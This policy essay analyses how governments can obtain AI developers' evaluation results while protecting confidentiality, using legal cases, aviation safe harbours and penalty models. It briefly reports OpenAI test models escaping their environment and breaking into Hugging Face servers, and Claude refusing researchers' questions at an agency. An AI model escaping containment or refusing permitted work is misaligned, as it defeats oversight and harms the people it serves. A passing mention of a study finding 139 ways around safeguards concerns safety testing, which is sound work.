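European institutions can also owe damages for a breach of confidence. In 1973 Stanley Adams, an executive at the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, secretly told the European Commission about the company's anticompetitive contracts. The Commission gave Roche copies of documents that helped it to identify him, and Swiss police arrested him. More than ten years later, in 1985, the European Court of Justice held the Commission liable but halved the damages because Adams's own carelessness was partly to blame.

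The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages American companies to tell the government about hacking threats, sets a stronger limit on reuse. Officials may use what they receive only for cybersecurity and a short list of other purposes, such as preventing deaths or prosecuting espionage. They may not use it to regulate the lawful activities of the company that shared it, though they may draw on it when writing new cybersecurity rules. The act also exempts the information from FOIA and protects companies from lawsuits over sharing it.

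This act covers only cyber threats, so a developer could probably use it to report a software flaw that its model had found, but not a worrying virology score. Its protections are also temporary. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit described below, they lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025. Congress then extended them twice, the second time only until September 30, 2026. The act still protects information that companies shared before a lapse, and an access arrangement should copy that clause.

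Even a permanent law can change in a crisis. American law once forbade the Census Bureau to pass on individuals' answers, but Congress suspended the rule in 1942. The next year the bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, a disclosure that Margo Anderson and William Seltzer made public in 2007. A government cannot misuse a transcript that it has deleted or never took away, which is another reason to leave hazardous material on the developer's computers.

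One clause of the June 2026 White House order addresses nearly all these fears by making access to models subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Officials decide what is appropriate, and a developer would need a signed agreement to enforce the requirements. With an agreement, it could claim damages in the Court of Federal Claims, but that court can seldom order an agency to keep a secret.

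### Separating testers from enforcers

A developer will speak more freely to an agency that cannot punish it. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has the power to fine companies or block their models. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, as is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which placed export controls on Anthropic's models in June. The bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy, and had never before used that authority to control access to an AI model.

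The controls do not seem to have been a punishment for sharing test results. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration first threatened the controls after learning that a foreign entity had gained access to Mythos. The White House said the entity had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Still, a developer that gives CAISI a bad result has no public assurance that the result will stay out of the bureau's files.

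Completely separating the testing agency from enforcement would be dangerous, because a tester who learned that a model was about to cause serious harm could not warn anyone able to stop it. The agency could instead pass on only findings that meet a written threshold, record who received them, and tell the developer the same day. The developer would then know when it had grounds to object, and an inspector general could compare the records with any later enforcement action.

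### The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because of a dispute over limits on the use of the company's models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the Pentagon acted under two different laws, after Anthropic had spoken publicly about its concerns. The designations let the Pentagon bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work. The case is the best recent evidence of how well American courts protect a developer from political retaliation, although it did not involve evaluation results.

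Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was invalid under the statute and was an unconstitutional attempt to punish the company for its speech. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other two to one.

The courts reached different conclusions partly because they applied different laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the appeals court did not dispute that the first law requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. But the court read the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, as requiring only a reasonable judgement that the product posed a risk. The dissenting judge thought that law required malicious intent too.

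The evidence in the appeal should worry any company thinking of sharing its results. The government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and argued that a refusal during a military operation could cost lives. Developers measure refusals in their routine evaluations, so a company that reported a high refusal rate would be giving the Pentagon the same kind of evidence, even if it did so in good faith.

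The case was still open in early December. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it on October 13, arguing that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a supporting brief from 17 former officials, who called it "the hallmark of pretext" that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, made his formal determination four days after announcing the result.

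The government opposed a rehearing on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

At present, a developer can prove unlawful retaliation in one court and still lose its government customers under another law. An access arrangement should therefore bar officials from using any law to retaliate. It should also adapt a rule that protects federal whistleblowers, under which an agency that punishes an employee soon after learning of a disclosure may have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. A similar rule for developers would make it harder for officials to invent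 a security reason afterwards.

### A director who lasted four days

Promises of confidentiality often come from a particular official, who may soon leave office. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. According to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, in which the department selected Chris Fall while Burns was still completing his onboarding.

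A government can reasonably worry about an official who would be testing his former employer's models, and critics raise the same objection to METR's social ties with Anthropic. But the administration could have kept Burns out of decisions about Anthropic and let him run everything else. CAISI needs people who know how developers test their models, and if the administration removed Burns because Anthropic was out of favour, other experts from the company have less reason to apply.

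The turnover continued in July, when Fall resigned and the department said his appointment had always been temporary. In November the White House fired Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who had helped design the framework for testing models before release. The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026) notes that Axios described his departure as amicable. A developer that had relied on a personal understanding with any of these men would have had to start again, so the limits on use need to bind the office and whoever takes over its files.

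### What happened when developers reported weaknesses in encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and banks, hospitals and armies depend on it. In 2026 developers found that their unreleased models were unexpectedly good at the mathematics behind it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about their progress. The developers thought they could plausibly break the encryption with enough computing power, but had not done so.

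The administration asked the companies to pause this research. The NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei could not establish whether every company agreed. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

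In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and were not publishing their methods. But they announced no pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

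In some ways this went well. Developers volunteered alarming results from unreleased models, and the results stayed secret for months. On December 2 the NSA urged agencies to move to newer encryption without those weaknesses. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI publicly supported the move. Nobody is known to have punished a company for reporting its results.

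After the companies disclosed their findings, they were asked to stop working on the subject. A competitor that had made the same discovery and kept quiet would not have been asked to stop. The NSA also breaks other countries' codes, so it might want to use a weakness that a developer reports. There is no public evidence that it has exploited these findings, though outsiders would be unlikely to know if it had.

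VandeHei adds that the administration has secretly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. Developers can't look up the rules for those decisions, so they can't predict what will happen when they share a bad result.

### Secrecy about the rules themselves

The government has also kept secret the framework under which developers share their models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that only participating companies would see the details. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the text under FOIA that month and sued four agencies on September 1.

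The agencies answered on October 30. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), they found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. The records included the seven-page framework and a draft executive order that discusses the government's legal authority. The other 28 were mostly emails telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have a model before its release.

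The agencies cited Exemption 4, among other exemptions, for those 28 records because the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. The rule that protects a developer's secrets also prevents the public from learning who gets early access to powerful models.

They relied partly on the national security exemption to withhold the framework, and that exemption applies only to properly classified information. Yet in August a White House official had told reporters that a document did not have to be published just because it was unclassified. Both positions may be lawful, because an agency can classify a record after someone requests it, but no court is known to have ruled on the question.

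Outsiders, including Congress, therefore cannot judge whether either side keeps the terms. If a developer withheld its five bad results, or an official passed them to the procurement office, outsiders could not tell whether the framework allowed it. Some companies also know little about the terms. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports worries that firms the White House had not briefed would stay out as a result.

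The government can also keep its own findings secret. In June Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes an earlier case from October 2024, under President Biden, in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems. The government never published the report, reportedly to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. Other developers could have used those findings to fix their own models.

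### The security case for withholding

Officials have good reasons to keep some of this secret. If the threshold for a dangerous hacking model were public, a developer could train its model to score just below it. Trusted partners hold powerful models before anyone else, so foreign spies could use a list of them to choose targets. Rivals can learn where to look from even a vague description of a weakness in encryption. The agencies warned in their October letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

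Many of the framework's critics accept part of this argument. In a coalition letter, the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked the president to publish the framework but conceded that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. Protect Democracy says it does not want the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

The security argument for secrecy is much weaker when applied to the rules on who may see a developer's results, what they may do with them, and what happens if they break the rules. Publishing these rules would not help anyone attack a computer. The UKUSA agreement worked despite staying secret for decades, but Britain and the United States could each respond to a breach by withholding intelligence. A developer relies instead on courts and legislators to restrain officials, and those courts and legislators need to know what the officials promised.

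Independent reviewers can still examine details that are kept secret. For example, a judge in a FOIA case can read the disputed records in private. In a letter released in August by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy, with a classified annex if necessary. An access arrangement could also have an unclassified explanation and a classified annex, and the agency could publish each year how many results it received, how many offices saw them, and how many breaches it found.

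OpenAI has shown that a company can explain a serious failure within weeks. In July 2026, models it was testing escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report about six weeks later, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published their own analysis the same day. Other developers could learn from both reports, but they cannot find out whether the government's framework tests for the same failure.

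### Safe harbours and aviation's example

A safe harbour protects people from punishment if they report a problem under set conditions. It encourages candour because the person who knows about a mistake is often the one who would be punished for it. It can also protect someone who deserves punishment, and aviation has decades of experience with both effects.

In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

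The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports. NASA removes the names before sharing them, and has received more than two million reports.

The FAA will not fine pilots or suspend their licences for an accidental violation if they report it to NASA within ten days and the FAA has not found them in violation during the previous five years. It can still record that they broke a rule. If a pilot does not meet these conditions, the FAA can punish a reported violation that it learns about from another source. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

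A separate FAA programme for companies shows how a safe harbour can go wrong. An airline that reports its own violation can usually avoid a fine if it stops the violation immediately. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory crack inspections on 46 aircraft. It said it had stopped flying them, but it flew them another 1,451 times before finishing the inspections. The FAA supervisor responsible for the airline knew and did not ground the planes.

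Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine in 2008, and Southwest later settled for $7.5 million. The Transportation Department's inspector general blamed an overly close relationship between the supervisor and the airline. The safe harbour's conditions were sensible, but the official responsible failed to enforce them.

A safe harbour for AI developers could follow the same division. A company that promptly reported a test result, or admitted that it had accidentally left one out, would face no penalty for what the report revealed. It would lose that protection if it had deliberately hidden the result, or came forward only after an inspector had asked about it. Immunity should never stop officials from acting on the danger. If one of the five bad results showed that a model could help someone make a virus, the government could still block the model's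 release, but it could not fine the company for what it had honestly reported.

Officials should also stay free to use evidence they find on their own. Under a 2002 law on critical infrastructure, agencies may not use information a company volunteers in good faith directly against it in a civil case, but they may use the same facts if they obtain them independently. Without that exception, a company facing an investigation could make all its incriminating evidence useless to prosecutors by putting it in a voluntary report.

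Aviation rules protect people who report voluntarily, but they also impose strict duties. Airlines must report accidents, and manufacturers must show that an aircraft is safe before they can sell it. Boeing could not have excused its employees' silence about the 2012 simulator test by saying that reporting to NASA was voluntary. A safe harbour for AI would likewise have to supplement, not replace, a duty to report evaluations.

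The anonymity NASA gives pilots who file reports would be much harder to copy. Hundreds of thousands of pilots fly in the United States, so a report without a name rarely identifies anyone. Only a few companies train frontier models, so an official who read about a new model's skill at virology could probably guess which one built it.

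## Making compliance worth more than withholding

A safe harbour removes the penalty for reporting a bad result, but the report can still delay a launch and send customers to a rival. An access arrangement therefore has to make hiding the result worse for the developer than disclosing it.

### The smallest penalty that deters

Suppose a developer gains g by hiding the five results. Officials catch it with probability p, and it then loses L. Hiding therefore costs pL on average, and a developer that cares only about money will hand the results over when:

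pL ≥ g

Payoffs in this section are in millions of dollars and are illustrative unless they come from a real law or company. Suppose a developer gains g = 40 by withholding results, and a random check of 20 register entries has a probability p = 0.68 of finding at least one of five false ones. To deter withholding, the penalty L must be at least 40/0.68, or about 59. A penalty equal to the gain would be too small, because the developer would escape it about a third of the time.

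The economist Gary Becker made this way of thinking about punishment influential with *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Its best-known implication, which Polinsky and Shavell explain in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005), is that a state can deter the same behaviour with a high fine and few inspections or a low fine and many, and the high fine is cheaper because inspectors cost money. But they also mention research suggesting that offenders facing heavier penalties work harder to avoid detection. If doubling L from 59 to 118 led a developer to hide its results well enough to halve p to 0.34, the expected loss would still be 40.

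The required penalty, L, also depends on how the developer cheats. If one of 100 entries is false, officials who check 20 have a 20% chance of finding it, so L would have to be 200. If they had a 2% chance of finding a result the developer never registered, L would have to be 2,000.

Catching the developer early greatly reduces the penalty needed for deterrence. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) models a case in which a developer caught cheating loses the gain and also incurs the penalty. The condition becomes p(g + L) ≥ g, and L needs to be only 19. This requires officials to find the hidden result before the launch and have the power to stop the launch.

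### When a developer can leave

Polinsky and Shavell point out that a fine can't exceed what the offender owns. The limit is much lower in a voluntary arrangement, because a developer can refuse to pay and leave, so it never loses more than V, the value of staying.

If V, the value of membership, is 30, even perfect detection would not deter withholding, because the developer gains 40 by hiding its results and loses only 30 when caught. At a detection rate of 68%, membership would have to be worth at least 59 to deter it.

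Monitoring therefore works only if membership is valuable or leaving is difficult. A contract could require a year's notice and oblige a departing developer to hand over the results of every test it had already begun. It could also require a deposit, which an honest developer would get back. With V at 30, a deposit of 29 would raise the possible loss to 59. A statute can prevent a domestic company from leaving at all.

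### Repeated dealings and the race

The value of staying usually arrives over time. Suppose membership is worth v = 10 a year, starting next year, and officials end it permanently if they catch the developer cheating. Let δ be the weight the developer puts on next year compared with this one. At δ = 0.9, a benefit of 10 next year is worth 9 today, the same benefit a year later is worth 8.1, and so on. All the future benefits together are worth δv/(1 − δ), so the developer complies when:

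pδv/(1 − δ) ≥ g

With the same g and p, δ must be at least 0.855.

| Weight on next year (δ) | Value of all future benefits | Expected loss from hiding | Developer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 190 | 129 | Hand over |
| 0.90 | 90 | 61 | Hand over |
| 0.855 | 59 | 40 | About equal |
| 0.75 | 30 | 20 | Hide |
| 0.50 | 10 | 7 | Hide |

A company that discounts the future by 5% to 10% a year, as many do, would comply. But δ also falls if the company doubts that the arrangement will still exist or matter next year. If a company with a δ of 0.95 sees a 20% chance each year that the arrangement will collapse, its effective δ falls to 0.76, and its expected loss from hiding results drops to about 22.

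A race also lowers δ, because a developer that expects its next release to decide who leads the industry has little reason to care about benefits that arrive afterwards. The developer also gains more from hiding a bad result before that release, so g rises as δ falls. The incentive to be honest is therefore weakest just before the release that officials most need to know about.

Developers respond to rivals, though not always by speeding up. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* notes that Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, even though Amodei had called for slower releases. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Amodei later said that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which a company thinking only about the next launch would not have done.

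*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) gives a reason to expect a high δ. There are so few frontier developers that they are almost certain to deal with one another again, like the diamond merchants and medieval traders whose small communities kept their members honest. The paper is about deals between developers, but a developer is just as certain to deal with its own government again. This argument is persuasive for ordinary releases, but less so when a developer expects its next release to put it so far ahead that it will no longer need anybody's goodwill.

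An arrangement can also be harder to begin when both sides expect it to last. The political scientist Fearon (1998) argued that states have to agree on terms before they can enforce them, and that they bargain harder over terms they expect to last. A developer that expects to share its results for twenty years may hold out for better protection, and the government gets nothing while they argue. If they agreed to revise the terms after two years, both would lose less by conceding early.

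### How large real fines are

Anthropic's accounts show how much the design of a fine matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives revenue of $4,585 million for 2025 and $16,286 million for the first half of 2026. The 2026 figure is about $90 million a day. The table assumes that Anthropic gained $40 million by hiding five results for 30 days.

| Design of the fine | Maximum for Anthropic | Chance of a full fine needed to deter |
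|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: $1 million per violation | $5 million, if each result counts separately | No chance is high enough |
| New York proposal, first violation: $1 million a day | $30 million | No chance is high enough |
| New York proposal, repeat violation: $3 million a day | $90 million | 44% |
| Earlier California bill: 10% of computing cost | $100 million, for a $1 billion training run | 40% |
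| EU: 3% of turnover, based on 2025 | $138 million | 29% |
| EU: 3% of turnover, based on the first half of 2026 alone | $489 million | 8% |

California's maximum fine equals about sixteen minutes of Anthropic's revenue. Legislators cut it from $10 million, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly, but even at the original level, five fines would have totaled only $50 million. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also ties the amount to the severity of the violation. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, based the fine on the cost of the computing used in training. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the fine would have reached 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A fine based on training cost can deter even a developer that has spent heavily on a model but not yet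 sold anything.

Daily fines give a company a reason to confess early. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes the proposal in the table, known as RAISE Act 2.0. Under it, a first violation would have to last 59 days for the fine to reach the 59 that the basic formula requires. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, also treated each day as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $1 million. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* suggests that this rule could be weaker than the state laws in one respect, because those laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to one fine a day.

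A fine based on turnover grows with the company, but with a delay. The European Commission's *Article 101* guidance bases the 3% maximum on turnover in the previous financial year. For most companies, 3% of annual turnover is about eleven days' sales. Anthropic grew so quickly that 3% of its 2025 turnover was only a day and a half of its sales in early 2026.

The gain from hiding a result could also be much larger than $40 million. If a four-week delay cost Anthropic a tenth of its sales during that time, it would lose about $250 million. The maximum European fine based on 2025 sales could not deter the company from hiding the result, even if the Commission caught every violation. The maximum based on sales in the first half of 2026 could, but only if the chance of a full fine were above 51%.

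By contrast, India's data protection law sets fines that are large compared with the cost of complying. In a worked example, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) assumes that a company saves 100 million rupees by ignoring the law and risks a fine of 2.5 billion, plus 1 billion in damage to its reputation. A 3% chance of incurring these losses is enough to deter it. The paper concludes that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. In California, five fines of $1 million would not outweigh a gain of $40 million even if detection were certain. The loss of customers after a scandal might, but neither the state nor the developer can know in advance how many would leave.

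### Benefits a developer would miss

A government can raise V by offering benefits, but a benefit deters cheating only if a company that cheats loses it. For example, a tax break that every AI company gets does not deter any of them from hiding a result.

Security agencies can offer developers threat intelligence that they cannot buy, such as which foreign spies are trying to recruit their staff. Walsh noted that states use shared intelligence as an incentive they can withdraw. It suits repeated dealings because it is useful only while fresh. However, officials could credibly threaten to withdraw only routine briefings. They could hardly keep quiet about an attempt to steal a dangerous model just because its owner had broken a reporting rule.

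Government contracts bring in money and reassure other customers, but they matter less as developers grow. Anthropic's $200 million defence contract was worth little more than two days of its revenue in early 2026. Linking contracts to disclosure also revives the fear that a procurement office will punish bad results. The terms would have to specify that a developer can lose a contract for withholding a result but never for reporting one.

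Developers would value a legal guarantee that only one agency can stop their models, and only on stated grounds. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. The danger would have to be near-term and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model. The bill would also override some state laws.

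This protection would be worth a lot to Anthropic, which lost two models to export controls for weeks in June. But the government would give up much of its freedom to respond to unforeseen dangers. The protection would also encourage disclosure only if developers that cheated lost it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that other duties have consequences only if developers remain liable for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour.

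There is little evidence on how well such bargains work. American prosecutors have long treated companies more leniently if they disclose their own wrongdoing and cooperate. Laufer (2017) argues that when this policy began, no body of research supported the compliance measures the government asked for in return.

*Faster clearance.* If officials have to approve a model before its release, they can move more quickly for a developer whose earlier reports proved complete. If a new model would raise Anthropic's sales by 5%, releasing it 20 days sooner would bring in about $90 million, so speed may be the most valuable thing a government can offer. Officials should save the time by starting their review when the developer first shares its results, not by skipping tests.

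An understaffed agency can't offer quick assessments. The Institute for Security and Technology says that a clearance requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with releases. It adds that, with about five frontier developers, having the government do the assessments could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

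### When penalties keep developers out

The conflict between joining and obeying is clearest when a developer can choose whether to join but cannot leave afterwards. Suppose the developer knows its next model will do badly in tests. It gains 30 from membership and loses 40 if it discloses the bad results. If officials catch it hiding them, it loses L but remains a member.

With a penalty of 20, the developer joins and hides the results. It expects to pay 0.68 × 20, or about 14, which leaves it 16 better off. With a penalty of 59, it would lose about 10 whether it hid the results or disclosed them, so it stays out. Officials don't get the bad results in either case, but with the higher penalty they can see that the developer is absent and ask why.

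Developers that see less than a 75% chance of a bad result still join, because they expect to lose less than 30 by disclosing. The developers that stay out are therefore the ones whose results officials most need.

Mistakes by officials also discourage honest developers from joining. Officials can take a crashed test for an abandoned one, or a lost log for a deleted one. If they wrongly penalise an honest developer with probability e, honesty no longer removes the risk of a penalty. The penalty L must then satisfy (p − e)L ≥ g to deter cheating and eL ≤ 30 for the honest developer to join.

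| Chance of penalising an honest developer | Smallest penalty that deters cheating | Largest penalty an honest developer will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | No limit |
| 10% | 69 | 300 |
| 20% | 84 | 150 |
| 30% | 106 | 100 |

When inspections have an error rate of 30%, no penalty can deter cheating without being too harsh on honest developers who are wrongly accused. Better inspection helps where a larger fine cannot, because it catches more cheats and accuses fewer honest developers.

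One way to avoid the conflict is to do without penalties. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes what it calls the managerial school, a group of scholars who found that states usually keep their treaties even when nobody enforces them. These scholars blame most breaches on vague wording, limited capacity or changed circumstances, and recommend clearer rules and technical help. Some AI cases fit this view. For example, better software would have helped more than a fine when Anthropic overlooked a set of transcripts in its search for security incidents.

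Downs and colleagues suspected that compliance was high because most treaties required states to do little more than they would have done anyway. They compared this with a school orchestra that plays few wrong notes because it has chosen easy music. In their model of two states with 100% tariffs and a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, retaliation lasting two periods is enough to enforce a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot enforce a cut of more than about 37%. A developer that shares only flattering results under a voluntary agreement may likewise comply perfectly because the agreement requires nothing it wouldn't have done anyway. Its good record is weak evidence of what it would do if officials asked for the rest.

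### Terms that deter cheating without deterring entry

Graduated sanctions start small and rise with repeated or more serious breaches. An agency might first require a correction, then publish the breach, then impose a fine, and finally delay the company's next release. This protects honest developers because false findings seldom recur. If an honest developer has a 30% chance of a false finding each year and the errors are independent, it has a 9% chance of two in a row. A developer that cheats every year has a 46% chance of two in a row. The cheat is about twice as likely as the honest developer to have one finding, and about five times as likely to have two.

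However, a mild first penalty lets every developer cheat once with little consequence, and a sensible developer would save that chance for its most important launch. The sanction should therefore depend on intent and danger as well as on the number of past breaches. A company that failed to register a routine coding test could get a warning, while one that deliberately hid a dangerous virology result would face the full penalty even for a first breach.

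If the same rules bind every competitor, no developer can opt out, and an honest one no longer falls behind by being honest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when breaking a safety rule costs more than keeping it, careful developers gain an advantage over careless ones. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that one company's carelessness could damage the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged nuclear power. Each company has a reason to spend less on safety, because its rivals would bear most of the cost of an accident. Requiring insurance could stop this, and might even raise developers' profits by preventing such an accident.

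*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of two companies, one that builds a general AI system and one that adapts it. In some cases, a minimum safety standard leaves both companies better off, because neither could trust the other to keep a private promise. But in other cases, a low minimum makes the system less safe than having no rule, because the builder cuts its safety spending and does only what the rule requires. The model covers safety spending rather than disclosure, but a short list of compulsory tests could have the same effect if developers dropped the tests that were not on it.

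California may extend its binding rules. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that experts advising Governor Newsom recommended in November that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing at every stage of development, and have the power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Legislators would have to turn these recommendations into law.

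Conditions on market access can reach companies based abroad. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) compares this approach with the EU's AI Act, which keeps noncompliant AI systems out of the European market. V then includes everything the company earns in that market. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from Europe, leaving would have cost it more than $3 billion in sales in the first half of 2026, far above any fine in the table. The threat is weaker for models used only internally.

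### Whether the government would keep its own promises

The same test applies to officials. Suppose an agency could gain 20 by passing a developer's bad results to a procurement office. The developer has a 0.3 probability of finding out, and if it does, it stops sharing results that are worth 10 a year to the agency. The agency keeps its promise of confidentiality only if its discount factor δ is at least 0.87.

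The officials who decide whether to break a promise often expect to leave soon, even though the government itself may last for centuries. An official with an even chance of still being in the post next year has a δ of at most 0.5. The future results are then worth at most 10 to that official, so losing them would not outweigh the gain from breaking the promise, even if discovery were certain. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar point about whole administrations. Cooperation on AI safety takes years or decades, while politicians work on much shorter timetables, as the fate of the 2023 reporting duty showed.

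Compulsory disclosure makes this problem worse because the developer can no longer punish a leak by refusing to share more results, as it could under a voluntary agreement. The agency can misuse one set of results and still receive the next. A government that compels disclosure therefore has to replace the developer's threat to stop sharing with a penalty that someone else enforces, such as damages awarded by a court.

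With a 30% chance of discovery, the damages for breaking the promise would have to be at least 67. If the agency had to log everyone who read the results and let an outside auditor check the log, the chance of discovery might rise to 90%, and damages of about 22 would be enough. But the treasury would pay the damages, so the official who broke the promise might not care. Personal consequences, such as dismissal, would deter that official more.

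Officials can also take the results and then fail to deliver the promised benefits. The two sides can limit that risk by trading in small steps. The developer hands over one quarter's results, the agency provides the promised briefing or decides on clearance by a fixed date, and only then is the next quarter's report due. If the agency fails to deliver, the developer has lost one quarter's bargaining power instead of a year's. However, a result showing immediate danger must reach officials at once, even if they have not yet delivered what they promised.

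## How existing arrangements have held up against defection

Governments have been collecting promises from AI developers since 2023, and the outcomes of some are now known. For each promise, it helps to ask what the company agreed to, what it did, who noticed, what consequences it faced for any failure, and whether access continued. Some of the promises below concern access only indirectly, but they show what developers do when a commitment becomes inconvenient.

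Companies' failures to share also differ in kind. A breach is proven if a court or regulator has found it, the company has admitted it, or the dates alone establish it; otherwise it is only alleged. A company that declines a request it had no duty to meet, or amends a policy it had the right to amend, has not broken a promise. By early December 2026, no court or regulator had publicly found that a frontier developer illegally withheld evaluation results from a government.

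### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to share with governments and other companies information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They looked for evidence in documents each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

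The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. All 16 companies had described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with a government.

A zero on that indicator does not prove a breach, because the companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they told officials. A company could brief the government regularly and still score zero. Google scored zero, although Politico had reported in April 2024 that the British institute tested its Gemini models before their full release.

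A company can also earn a point without being candid. OpenAI and Anthropic earned their points by signing the August 2024 agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. A company that showed officials 95 good results and withheld five bad ones would have scored the same as one that showed all 100.

Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments. The White House created no way to monitor them, and much of the wording was too vague to determine what would count as keeping them. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish what they have done six months after making a commitment. The commitments survived the change of president in 2025, unlike the reporting duty in Biden's executive order, but a company could honour them by doing very little.

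### Britain's wait for pre-release access

In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government early or priority access to their models for safety research. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, governments and leading developers backed testing models before release. Neither announcement specified when access would begin or how much of a model testers would see.

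By April 2024, according to Politico, OpenAI and Meta had not let the institute test their forthcoming models. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without such a test, though it was discussing future access. Its co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. The Financial Times had reported in February that the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and how the institute would give feedback.

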